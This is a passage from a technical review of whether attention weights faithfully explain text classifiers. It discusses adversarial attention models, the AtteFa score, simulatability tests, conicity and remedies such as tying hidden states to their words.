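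Much of the disagreement comes down to what a rival model is evidence about. Its attention map describes the rival, and the rival may work differently inside. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this by training adversaries in two ways. One kind took over all the parameters of the base model, which stayed frozen while the researchers optimised for different attention. The other was an entirely new model. For BiLSTMs, both kinds reached a JSD of at least 0.61 on all three datasets, but their accuracy was very different:

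| Dataset | Base model | Adversary with frozen parameters | New adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| SST | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

A small transformer showed the same pattern on IMDb and, less strongly, on the other two datasets. Meister and colleagues infer that a new adversary keeps its accuracy by redistributing information among the hidden states. If it attends to "was" instead of "waste", its encoder may have moved the information from "waste" into the hidden state for "was".

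A result from Wen and colleagues fits this account. They found that in ordinary BiLSTM classifiers, hidden states with higher attention weights also carried more information about the output. This relation was almost as strong in the adversaries, although the weights had shifted to other words. The adversaries apparently still attended to the informative hidden states, which were now at different word positions.

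A rival model undermines the inference from important hidden states to important words, along with any claim that a classifier has to attend to certain words to do the task. It does not prove that the base model's weights misdescribe the base model, because those weights may correctly identify the hidden states that mattered.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, raise two objections to the test. The first is that the adversary has to copy the base model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. This probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data, and so towards similar attention, which would make rivals seem rarer than they are. The objection applies if the question is whether other good classifiers have different attention, but not if it is whether the same predictions are compatible with different attention, because the same predictions include the mistakes.

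Their second objection is that a high JSD shows that the attention differs, but not whether the new weights are absurd or another reasonable choice. If a review contains five words of praise, two models could each concentrate on a different one, and both would be reasonable. This objection is harder to answer because telling the two cases apart requires knowing which words are relevant, and most of the datasets have no such annotations.

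Tutek and Šnajder reproduced the experiment, but trained some base models to predict masked words as well as the label, which keeps each hidden state closer to its own word. Apart from one outlier on Diabetes, adversaries of these models had a larger TVD for a given change in attention.

### AtteFa: turning the adversary into a score

A curve takes many training runs, and someone with a single classifier may want a number. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, proposed one called AtteFa, short for "attention faithfulness". They replaced KL in the loss with JSD, which has a fixed maximum. This allowed them to scale both terms to run from 0 to 1 and drop λ:

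TVD/0.5 − JSD/0.693

They train an adversary with this loss and divide one scaled distance by the other:

AtteFa = (TVD/0.5) / (JSD/0.693), with any value above 1 counted as 1

A score near 0 means the adversary changed its attention a lot and its predictions very little, which Amini and Kosseim interpret as unfaithful attention. For a BiLSTM on SST, the average TVD was 0.034 and the average JSD was 0.626. These scale to 0.068 and 0.903, giving an AtteFa score of about 0.075. With an MLP encoder, the TVD was 0.173 and the JSD was 0.656, giving a score of about 0.36.

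The maximum TVD is 0.5 here because their classifiers output only the probability of "positive". The sum in the TVD formula therefore has one term, which makes the TVD half of what two class probabilities would give. Wiegreffe and Pinter's TVDs are probably halved as well, since the two teams' values are close for the most extreme adversaries on IMDb (0.039 and 0.038). If so, a TVD of 0.014 means that the probability changed by 0.028 on average.

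These are the average scores from nine adversaries per model, along with the F1 scores of the MLPs:

| Dataset | AtteFa, BiLSTM | AtteFa, MLP | F1, MLP base model | F1, MLP adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.665 | 0.134 |
| Anemia | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.915 | 0.832 |
| SST | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.816 | 0.605 |
| IMDb | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.882 | 0.158 |
| AG News | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.956 | 0.610 |
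| 20 Newsgroups | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.878 | 0.340 |

The MLP has a higher AtteFa score than the BiLSTM on every dataset. Amini and Kosseim attribute this to the BiLSTM's ability to move information between positions. At one point they write that the MLP adversaries have a lower TVD and therefore a higher AtteFa. This must be a slip, because a lower TVD would lower the score, and their results show a higher TVD for the MLP on all six datasets (0.190 against 0.038 on IMDb, for example).

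Amini and Kosseim checked the measure on artificial sentiment datasets in which they controlled how many words were informative. Each text has 50 to 100 tokens. A set number are positive or negative words that match the label, and the rest are the word "something". If many words are informative, attention can shift among them without affecting the prediction, so the score should be low.

| Informative words per text | AtteFa, BiLSTM | AtteFa, MLP |
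|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 25% of the text | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 50% of the text | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 75% of the text | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 100% of the text | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The MLP scores fall broadly as expected, from 0.82 when one word is informative to almost zero when at least three quarters of the words are. The BiLSTM scores are low throughout, even when only one word reveals the label.

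### What a high AtteFa score means

The MLP scores look less convincing next to the adversaries' F1 scores. With one informative word per text, the nine adversaries had an average F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.975 for the base model. Six had an F1 of 0.000 and three had 0.662, which is about what a classifier gets on this balanced dataset by labeling every text positive. Each adversary evidently gave every text the same label.

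Such a collapse largely determines the score. Suppose the base model is confident and right, half the texts are positive, and the adversary returns the same probability for every text. The average gap between the two models is then 0.5 whatever that probability is, so the TVD is 0.25 and the scaled TVD is 0.5. If the JSD is close to its maximum, AtteFa is also about 0.5. The MLP scored about 0.5 with two, five and ten informative words, and in all three cases every adversary had an F1 of either 0.000 or 0.662. With one informative word it scored 0.82. The ratio was higher because the attention moved less, with a JSD of 0.393 compared with 0.670 for two words. The predictions were not worse, since the TVD was slightly lower than with two words.

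The loss function encourages this, because a perfect copy of the base model has a loss of 0, whereas a collapsed adversary with very different attention has a lower loss of about 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Wiegreffe and Pinter used a small λ, which made imitation the priority. Removing it puts a very high weight on different attention. Most of the adversaries end up near the maximum JSD, so AtteFa measures little more than the TVD at the right-hand end of the curve. A classifier whose curve stays flat until the very end could therefore get the same score as one whose curve rises steadily.

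A collapse also doesn't prove that no good rival exists. When a quarter of the words were informative, five of the nine MLP adversaries scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the other four scored below 0.005 with a perfect F1. Those four show that completely different attention can reproduce the predictions, so training failed to find it in the other five cases. The lowest score is therefore better evidence of whether a good rival exists than the reported average of 0.27, which describes neither group.

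Even when only one word is informative, a rival model might be possible in principle. An MLP could give that word 2% of the attention and compensate by learning evidence fifty times as strong, much as a retrained model can compensate for uniform weights. Training may not find this solution, and the score doesn't show whether a rival is impossible or just hard to train.

A low AtteFa score is therefore more trustworthy than a high one. On SST, the BiLSTM adversaries had an F1 of 0.823, against 0.830 for the base model, with a JSD of 0.626, so a rival with different attention does exist for that classifier. The MLP's higher scores on real data are consistent with more faithful attention, but the IMDb adversaries, with an F1 of 0.158, show only that this procedure did not produce a rival.

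Differences in class balance and text length also make scores hard to compare between datasets. A collapsed adversary scores lower if most texts belong to one class. On Diabetes, where about a fifth of the test summaries are positive, an MLP adversary that found no positive cases scored 0.31, not 0.5. If a base model spreads its attention evenly over 19 words, the JSD to any other weights is at most 0.59, so dividing by 0.693 makes the score somewhat too high.

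The scaling of the TVD also assumes that the model has a single output. If the model gives a separate probability for each class, the TVD can reach 1 and the scaled TVD can reach 2, so scores would not be comparable without a different divisor. Amini and Kosseim limit the method to binary classification for now.

They also used the test data to choose which version of each model to keep. For the adversary, they kept the version with the lowest loss on the test texts, which gives it a small advantage and makes AtteFa slightly too low. Wiegreffe and Pinter had done the same for their SST adversaries.

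The Diabetes dataset shows how much the result can depend on the base model and the loss. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's results, an adversary with the maximum JSD had a TVD of 0.067, which corresponds to an AtteFa of 0.13. Amini and Kosseim got an AtteFa of 0.04 for nominally the same dataset and architecture. They attribute the difference mainly to their base model, which had an F1 of 0.733 instead of 0.775, but changing the loss from KL to JSD may also have contributed. By their score, a BiLSTM's attention on Diabetes is among the least faithful of the six, although learned weights improved performance most on this dataset.

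Finally, the method needs changes to work on models with several attention heads. An adversary could swap two heads and adjust the later layers to match. Each head would then seem to attend to different words than before, even though the model did the same computation. Bali and colleagues avoid this problem in their seed comparisons by matching similar heads first, and an adversarial test would need a similar step.

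## Giving the weights to another learner

Two classifiers can make the same predictions while weighting different words, and their weights may still differ in how useful they are to another learner. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM and its attention layer with a simpler network, an MLP that processes each word separately. They gave the MLP attention weights for each text, in both training and testing, and it used them to average its hidden states. The MLP only had to learn how much evidence each word provides for the correct label.

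They compared uniform weights, weights that the MLP learned for itself, weights from the trained BiLSTM, and weights from the adversaries trained to copy the BiLSTM's predictions with different attention. These are the MLP's F1 scores:

| Dataset | Uniform | Self-learned | From the BiLSTM | From the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
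| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the MLP did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it also outperformed a BiLSTM with uniform weights, scoring 0.753 to 0.706 on Diabetes and 0.905 to 0.879 on IMDb. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights are not arbitrary and encode a measure of word importance "which is not model-dependent".

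Some of these differences are small. On SST, the MLP scored 0.007 higher with the BiLSTM's weights than with self-learned ones, and each condition has one reported score, with no measure of variation across training runs. The drop with adversarial weights is much larger. On balanced datasets such as SST and IMDb, labelling everything positive gives an F1 of about 0.67, so scores of 0.592 and 0.700 suggest that the MLP learned very little from the adversaries' weights.

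### The Anemia exception

On Anemia, the adversary's weights were as helpful as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most Anemia summaries are positive and that positive summaries in such datasets tend to contain a few indicative words, which an adversary cannot easily move attention away from. Its attention therefore stayed closer to the original on Anemia (a JSD of about 0.58) than on the other datasets (more than 0.61).

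That small gap could still explain such a different result, because similar JSDs can go with very different weights on the indicative words. Suppose one indicative word has a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.7 is spread thinly over 2,000 words. If an adversary leaves 0.1 on the indicative word and puts 0.9 on an irrelevant one, the JSD is 0.58. The indicative word still has about 200 times the average weight, and an MLP can compensate for the loss by learning evidence three times as strong. If the adversary also removes the last 0.1, the JSD rises only to about 0.69, but the MLP has almost nothing left to learn from. The real Anemia weights may look different, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's explanation is more plausible than the JSD values alone suggest.

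### Does helping an MLP show faithfulness?

For this test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversaries trained with λ = 0.001, which favours different attention more strongly than the settings used for their best adversaries. The Diabetes adversary's own F1 fell to 0.690 at this setting. Its weights therefore came from a degraded classifier, and their low score in the MLP is weak evidence about adversaries that classify as well as the original.

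This objection does not apply to the other datasets, where the adversaries scored 0.938 on Anemia, 0.815 on SST and 0.905 on IMDb, close to their base models' scores. The IMDb adversary classified well, but its weights were still a poor guide for the MLP. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a reason not to treat adversarial weights as equally good explanations.

However, the adversary's encoder may have moved the evidence from "waste" to the position of "was", as Meister and colleagues suggested. The MLP would then receive the large weight on "was" without the hidden state that contains the evidence. It would have only the embedding of "was", which is the same in every review. The adversary's weights can therefore be useless to the MLP even when they faithfully explain the adversary's predictions.

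Weights can also help an MLP without being faithful to the model they came from. Weights taken from a dictionary of sentiment words would probably help it classify film reviews, even though no BiLSTM produced them. The MLP is trained to predict the correct label, so weights that accurately showed a BiLSTM's reliance on a misleading cue would make the MLP less accurate. A measure of word importance that does not depend on the model is therefore weak evidence about how a particular model works.

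High scores suggest that the BiLSTM gives more weight to words that are informative on their own, rather than mainly to positions, such as full stops, where it has stored a summary. But the MLP can also get a high score in another way.

### How weights can reveal the prediction

The BiLSTM processes each test text before the MLP receives the weights, so the weights may encode the BiLSTM's prediction. In an extreme case, the BiLSTM could put a weight of 0.9 on a full stop when it classifies a review as positive and on a comma when it classifies one as negative. The MLP would only need to learn evidence of +5 for full stops and −5 for commas to reproduce nearly all of the BiLSTM's predictions, even though the weights would not explain any of them.

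Normal training does not reward such a code, but a milder version can arise anyway. Consider two short reviews, "critics called it dull but it is fun" and "critics called it fun but it is dull". They contain the same words, so an MLP that learns its own weights gives both the same score. A BiLSTM can learn that the clause after "but" matters more. Suppose it gives the adjective in that clause a weight of 0.7 and the other adjective 0.1. An MLP that uses these weights, and counts "fun" as +1 and "dull" as −1, scores the reviews +0.6 and −0.6. It classifies both correctly because the weights reflect what the BiLSTM learned from the word order.

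The maps in this example are reasonable explanations, but they also leak the prediction. Pruthi and colleagues argue more generally that genuine and trivial explanations can both encode the output, which makes their quality hard to judge when the learner receives them at test time.

Leakage would help explain why the MLP with the BiLSTM's weights did as well on IMDb as the BiLSTM itself (0.905 and 0.902), although the MLP cannot use word order. But the MLP could also score this well if word order hardly matters for these reviews and the BiLSTM is better than the MLP at finding informative words. Comparing errors would help separate the two explanations, because if the weights reveal the prediction, the MLP should repeat the BiLSTM's errors more often than an MLP with its own weights does. Leakage does not always occur. The adversaries also processed the whole text and mostly made the same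 predictions as the BiLSTM, yet on SST and IMDb the MLP could not recover those predictions from the adversaries' weights.

### Explanation as communication

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats communicating a classifier's prediction as the goal of an explanation. An explainer selects a few words from a text and passes them to a "layperson", which is either a simple linear model or a human. The layperson uses those words to guess the classifier's prediction. The communication success rate is the share of texts for which the guess matches the prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

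The classifier was a recurrent network with attention. The messages contained five words for SST, four for SNLI and ten for the other datasets. For SNLI, the words came from the premise and the layperson also saw the whole hypothesis. These are the success rates of the linear model, in percent:

| How the explainer chose the words | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
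| Gradient × input | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

Attention had the highest rate on every dataset. Its narrow lead over erasure is not very informative, because this version of erasure is largely an attention method itself. It repeatedly selects the word with the largest attention weight, blanks it out and reruns the classifier. Attention's lead over gradients is clearer, and it also appeared with laypeople. Given five words from each of 200 film reviews, they guessed the classifier's decision 89% of the time with words selected by attention and 74% with words selected by gradients.

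The choice of words also gave the linear model information that it did not get from the full text. On Yelp, the model predicted the correct rating for 68.8% of reviews using all the words, and for 70.2% using only the ten words with the most attention. Treviso and Martins found that success first rose with message length and then fell. They expected this because a message containing the whole document gives no information about how the classifier behaves.

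They also trained an explainer together with a linear model as the layperson, to maximise the pair's success rate. To prevent the two models from inventing a trivial code, they banned very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time. On film reviews, people guessed the decision correctly 97% of the time from messages averaging 2.7 words. On SNLI, the linear model succeeded 93.5% of the time but people only 58%, compared with 72% when they saw words chosen by attention. The two models had probably developed a code that people could not read, despite the precautions. A high success rate between models is therefore weak evidence that their messages explain the classifier's decisions.

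### Withholding explanations at test time

Pruthi and colleagues avoid this kind of leakage by giving explanations to the student only during training. Their measure is simulation accuracy, the share of new texts on which the student f_S and the teacher f_T give the same label:

A(f_S, f_T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over test texts.

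In their main experiment, the teacher was a BERT classifier trained on IMDb, and each explanation consisted of the 10% of tokens that a method scored highest. Students learned from these tokens in one of two ways. Attention regularisation rewards a student for attending to the highlighted tokens. Multitask learning requires a student to predict both the label and the highlighted tokens, so it also works for students without an attention layer. The researchers also tested random highlights and a trivial code that marks the first tenth of the text for a positive prediction and the second tenth for a negative one.

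The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for two kinds of student. The BERT student used attention regularisation, and the BiLSTM student, which had no attention, used multitask learning.

| Explanation | BERT, 1,000 texts | BERT, 2,000 texts | BiLSTM, 4,000 texts | BiLSTM, 8,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
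| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention was the most helpful explanation for BERT students and among the most helpful for BiLSTM students. The BiLSTM results matter because these students could not use attention regularisation, which might favour explanations that are themselves attention weights.

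But the gain of 7.0 points for the BiLSTM with 4,000 texts exaggerates the value of attention. Random highlights raised the same student's accuracy by 4.7 points, perhaps because the extra task made its training more stable. The trivial code beat the control by 6.3 points for this student, although Pruthi and colleagues write that it did not outperform the control. Random highlights are a fairer baseline, and attention beats them by about two points with either amount of training data.

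The students do not see explanations for the test texts, so the explanations cannot reveal the answers, but simulation accuracy still does not measure faithfulness. The teacher was right about 93.5% of the time, so anything that helps a student recognise sentiment also helps it imitate the teacher. LIME came first on two tests that remove words and measure the change in the teacher's output, although it did little for the BERT students. Pruthi and colleagues attribute LIME's success on those tests to its being fitted on similarly altered texts.

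They also used 30 crowdworkers as students. The crowdworkers saw 40 film reviews with highlighted words and the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for 20 new reviews. Half of the reviews were ones the model had misclassified, so that people could not succeed just by judging the sentiment. Their guesses were 69% accurate after attention highlights, 68% after LIME highlights and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study gives no evidence that attention highlights help people predict a model's output.

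### Training explanations to teach

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned the student's success into a training signal for the explanations. Their teacher was a small transformer with 48 attention heads, which needs some rule for combining 48 sets of weights into one map. Their method gives each head a coefficient. The student first learns from the teacher's labels and maps, and the method then adjusts the coefficients according to how well the student imitates the teacher on other texts without seeing any maps. The teacher itself does not change. These are the median simulation accuracies on IMDb, in percent:

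| Explanation | 500 texts | 1,000 texts | 2,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, average of all heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, average of the last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Attention, learned coefficients | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

For the same teacher, last-layer attention was slightly worse than no explanation when the student learned from 500 texts, but raised accuracy by nearly seven points with 2,000. The usefulness of attention for teaching therefore depends on which heads the map includes and how many texts the student learns from. Feedback on the student's performance gave the learned coefficients an advantage over the fixed averages. Every student also had to match the maps with its own attention, which may have put the gradient methods at a disadvantage.

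The learned maps also agreed better than the average of all heads with words that people had marked as reasons, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.68 (0.5 is chance). Fernandes and colleagues see this as support for using student success to judge and improve explanations, but they advise caution about judging explanations by this measure alone.

### Successors in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether to show explanations at test time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs and also gives it explanations for new texts. The paper acknowledges that natural-language explanations can leak the label, but argues that explanations made of input features add no information. This does not follow, because the words are already in the text but the choice of which ones to highlight comes from the model being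 explained, and the trivial code shows that this choice can reveal the label completely.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to the MLP diagnostic. The study combined importance maps from a trained teacher with the attention scores in a student's encoder, during both training and testing. Each map shows how much each source token matters for each token of the translation. For German to English, multiplying the student's scores by the teacher's attention map raised BLEU from 25.8 to 45.8. Maps from Integrated Gradients raised it to 35.4, while random maps lowered it to 23.0.

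The researchers computed these maps from the reference translation, so at test time the student received information derived from the sentence it had to produce. They acknowledge this, call it an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank explanation methods. The random maps show that the content of a map matters, but they don't show whether the benefit comes from the teacher's way of translating or from clues about the reference translation.

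Even the ranking may partly reflect how well a map suits the student. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each method's maps. The better it identified the three most important source tokens, the more that method's maps had improved translation, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. Translation quality also depended on how the scores were combined. With attention from a larger teacher, mBART, multiplying the scores raised German–English BLEU by 12.9 points, but adding, averaging or replacing them lowered it by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

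Other recent studies use a language model as the learner. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a language model to predict another model's answers to new questions about a passage, with and without an explanation of an earlier answer. Explanations that named the most important sentence raised the share of exact matches by about 14 percentage points on average, while those that named single tokens had almost no effect. They also trained student models on the explanations. Results from the two tests correlated well for step-by-step reasoning, but weakly or negatively for explanations built from importance scores. Hong and Roth left out attention, partly because researchers still dispute its faithfulness.

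They also tested whether an explanation helps predict the answers of the model that produced it more than those of other models. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, which is also a likely reason why a BiLSTM's attention weights help an MLP.

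A capable learner may predict the classifier almost as well without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A learner that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50% of the time. Language models given only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, and explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral labels, an "explanation" that merely named the predicted class beat every real method they compared. They recommend including such a leakage baseline and testing on many of the classifier's errors, where knowing the task is not enough to predict the classifier's output.

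## Why the encoder and the attention function change the result

Attention weights agreed better with gradient scores, and had higher AtteFa scores, with an MLP encoder than with a BiLSTM, although both encoders fed the same kind of attention layer. The most likely reason is that a BiLSTM can move evidence from one word's position to another's. The weight on position t then applies to whatever the encoder stored there, which may have little to do with word t.

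Suppose a classifier sorts short texts into sport and politics, and its input is "football is life". With an MLP, the hidden state at "is" depends only on that word, which is no evidence of the topic. A BiLSTM processes "football" before "is", so it can store the topic in the hidden state at "is". Say the BiLSTM's three hidden states carry evidence for sport of +1, +3 and +1, and the attention weights are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The score is 2.60, the probability of sport is 0.93, and the attention map highlights "is". If we erase the weight on "football" and rescale the others, the score rises to 2.78, so the word looks unimportant. But if we delete "football" from the text, the encoder loses its only evidence for sport, and the probability may drop to about 0.50.

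Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh mention a similar case, in which the state at the end-of-sentence marker captures the sentence's general topic. The same can happen in transformers. According to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a layer cannot add to the total information in a text's hidden states, but it can increase the amount at one position.

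Tutek (2022), in the thesis *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling of text*, points out that nothing in a recurrent network ensures that a hidden state retains information about the word at its position. Tutek distinguishes two faults. In lateral information leakage, information from neighbouring positions overpowers the word's own information. In vertical information blockage, the network's gates erase the word's information before it reaches the hidden state.

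### Hidden states that resemble one another

If leakage makes all the hidden states alike, it hardly matters how the attention layer weights them. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the resemblance with a quantity called conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

conicity = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄), where h̄ = (1/n) Σⱼ hⱼ

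Conicity is 1 if every hidden state points in the same direction. For n unrelated vectors it is roughly 1/√n, so the baseline is about 0.25 for a sentence in SST and 0.02 for a hospital summary. The hidden states of ordinary LSTM classifiers had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77. A weighted average of vectors in such a narrow cone stays inside the cone, so shuffling the weights tends to give a similar average.

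The researchers tried two ways to spread the hidden states out. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the usual design but adds conicity to the training loss as a penalty. The table compares the Diversity LSTM with an ordinary LSTM and an MLP, all with attention. CNN in the table is the dataset of questions about news stories.

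| Dataset | Accuracy, LSTM | Conicity, LSTM | Accuracy, Diversity LSTM | Conicity, Diversity LSTM | Accuracy, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 0.68 | 80.0 | 0.20 | 80.1 |
| IMDb | 89.5 | 0.69 | 88.5 | 0.08 | 88.3 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 0.61 | 92.0 | 0.08 | 85.4 |
| Anemia | 88.5 | 0.46 | 90.1 | 0.09 | 88.3 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 0.56 | 77.0 | 0.12 | 75.4 |
| CNN | 63.1 | 0.45 | 58.2 | 0.06 | 37.4 |

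The penalty lowered scores by less than two points on most datasets and by about five on CNN. The Orthogonal LSTM was less reliable, losing 5.3 points on Diabetes and 8.8 on CNN but gaining 16 on one of the bAbI tasks.

Attention did better on nearly every test in the new models. Decisions changed after fewer erasures, and shuffling the weights changed the output much more. The correlation with gradient scores rose on every dataset except SNLI, for example from 0.71 to 0.83 on SST and from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp. (This is Pearson's correlation, which Mohankumar and colleagues preferred because of the noise in Kendall's tau.)

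The shuffling result follows almost directly from the penalty, since pushing the hidden states apart makes their weighted average depend more on the weights. The drop in attention to punctuation is more informative. Punctuation marks make up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews, but they received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. The researchers also searched for short extracts that were enough for each model to make its prediction. On SST, the ordinary model's extracts averaged 24% of the text and received 35% of its attention, while the Diversity LSTM's averaged 17.5% and received 62%. Annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's maps to the ordinary model's for 72% of Yelp reviews and 62% of SNLI pairs.

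Conicity is only a rough guide to whether attention weights are interchangeable, because it ignores the final layer. For example, the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but a final layer with θ = (0, 5) gives them evidence of +5 and −5, so the attention weights decide the prediction. Conversely, a hundred hidden states at right angles to one another have a conicity of 0.1 but can all carry the same evidence.

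Spreading out the hidden states also doesn't guarantee that each one describes its own word. In "football is life", the state at "is" could still hold the topic as long as the other two hold something different. The drop in attention to punctuation suggests that this usually didn't happen, but the penalty doesn't rule it out.

### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder tried to strengthen the link between each hidden state and its own word directly. They blame the training objective, which rewards a classifier for the right label and gives it no reason to preserve individual words. One of their remedies, called tying, penalises the squared distance between each hidden state hₜ and its word's embedding xₜ:

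(δ/n) Σₜ ‖hₜ − xₜ‖²

The number δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is the masked-word training mentioned earlier, which hides 15% of the words at random. For comparison, they also attached a copy of the embedding to each hidden state (concatenation). The table gives F1 scores in percent for a BiLSTM with additive attention, and the points lost when they shuffled the trained weights.

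| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss, ordinary | Loss, concatenated | Loss, tied | Loss, masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

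Tying lowered F1 by about a point on most datasets and made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights. Concatenation had little effect except on 20 Newsgroups, even though it guarantees that every position contains its word. The classifier can still ignore the copy of the word and use the context stored beside it. Concatenation therefore removes blockage but not leakage, which suggests that leakage does more to make the weights interchangeable.

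A second measure supports this. Tutek and Šnajder put all the attention on one position at a time and recorded the final layer's output probability. In the ordinary SST classifier, most positions, including those with neutral words, gave almost the same probability as the full sentence. The average for correctly classified texts was 0.712, where 0.5 would mean that a position carries no evidence. Tying lowered the average to 0.586. Adding the embedding to the hidden state lowered it only to 0.685, although this version retained more information about frequent words than tying did.

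Some of the losses in the table look larger than they are. When Tutek and Šnajder gave the tied IMDb model uniform weights, its F1 fell to about 31, whereas labelling every review positive would score about 67. Under uniform weights, many neutral words pull the model's output towards zero, where a small bias can push most reviews into the same class. Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability*, therefore added the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). If the predicted probability for a positive review falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the predicted label stays the same, but the review's contribution to the Brier score rises from 0.01 to about 0.20. According to Tutek, the remedies lowered the F1 of models with altered weights by 0.14 on average and raised their Brier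 score by 0.07.

The thesis also reports how much attention went to words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. Tying raised these words' share of attention from about 25% to 38% on SST and from 26% to 46% on IMDb. We would expect this increase if the weights had moved back towards meaningful words. The dictionary is incomplete, so the true shares are probably higher.

### Adding a score for each word

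*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) keeps the encoder unchanged but multiplies each attention weight αᵢ by a learned score rᵢ. Each word in the vocabulary has its own score, which is the same in every text. The classifier then combines the hidden states hᵢ as Σᵢ αᵢrᵢhᵢ. In the simplest version, Lin-TaSc, the model learns one number per word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and sums the entries of the result to get r.

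They repeated Serrano and Smith's cumulative test, but deleted the words from the text itself. The table shows the average percentage of words they had to delete to change the decision, for the attention ranking and the product ranking (weight × gradient). A lower percentage means a better ranking. GRU is a recurrent encoder similar to the LSTM, and CNN here means a convolutional network.

| Encoder | Weight | Weight, with word scores | Weight × gradient | Weight × gradient, with word scores |
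|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 41 | 43 | 17 | 15 |
| CNN | 45 | 47 | 27 | 16 |
| BiLSTM | 56 | 48 | 44 | 20 |
| GRU | 57 | 45 | 43 | 16 |
| BERT | 59 | 46 | 52 | 29 |

Without word scores, the explanations get worse as the encoder mixes in more context. Word scores remove most of that difference for the recurrent encoders, but mainly when the ranking uses gradients. Rankings by weight alone improve much less, and for every encoder except BERT they get worse at finding a single word whose deletion changes the decision. For the BiLSTM, they found such a word in 4.8% of texts with word scores and 6.2% without.

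This is because the score is now z = Σᵢ αᵢrᵢ(θ·hᵢ). The gradient with respect to αᵢ is rᵢ(θ·hᵢ), which includes the word score rᵢ, but the attention weight αᵢ does not include it. Some of the information about importance has moved into rᵢ, so a map of the attention weights leaves it out. Chrysostomou and Aletras improved an explanation that combines attention, gradients and word scores. Colouring words by attention weight alone may give a worse map than before.

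### How a BiLSTM can do well on one test and badly on others

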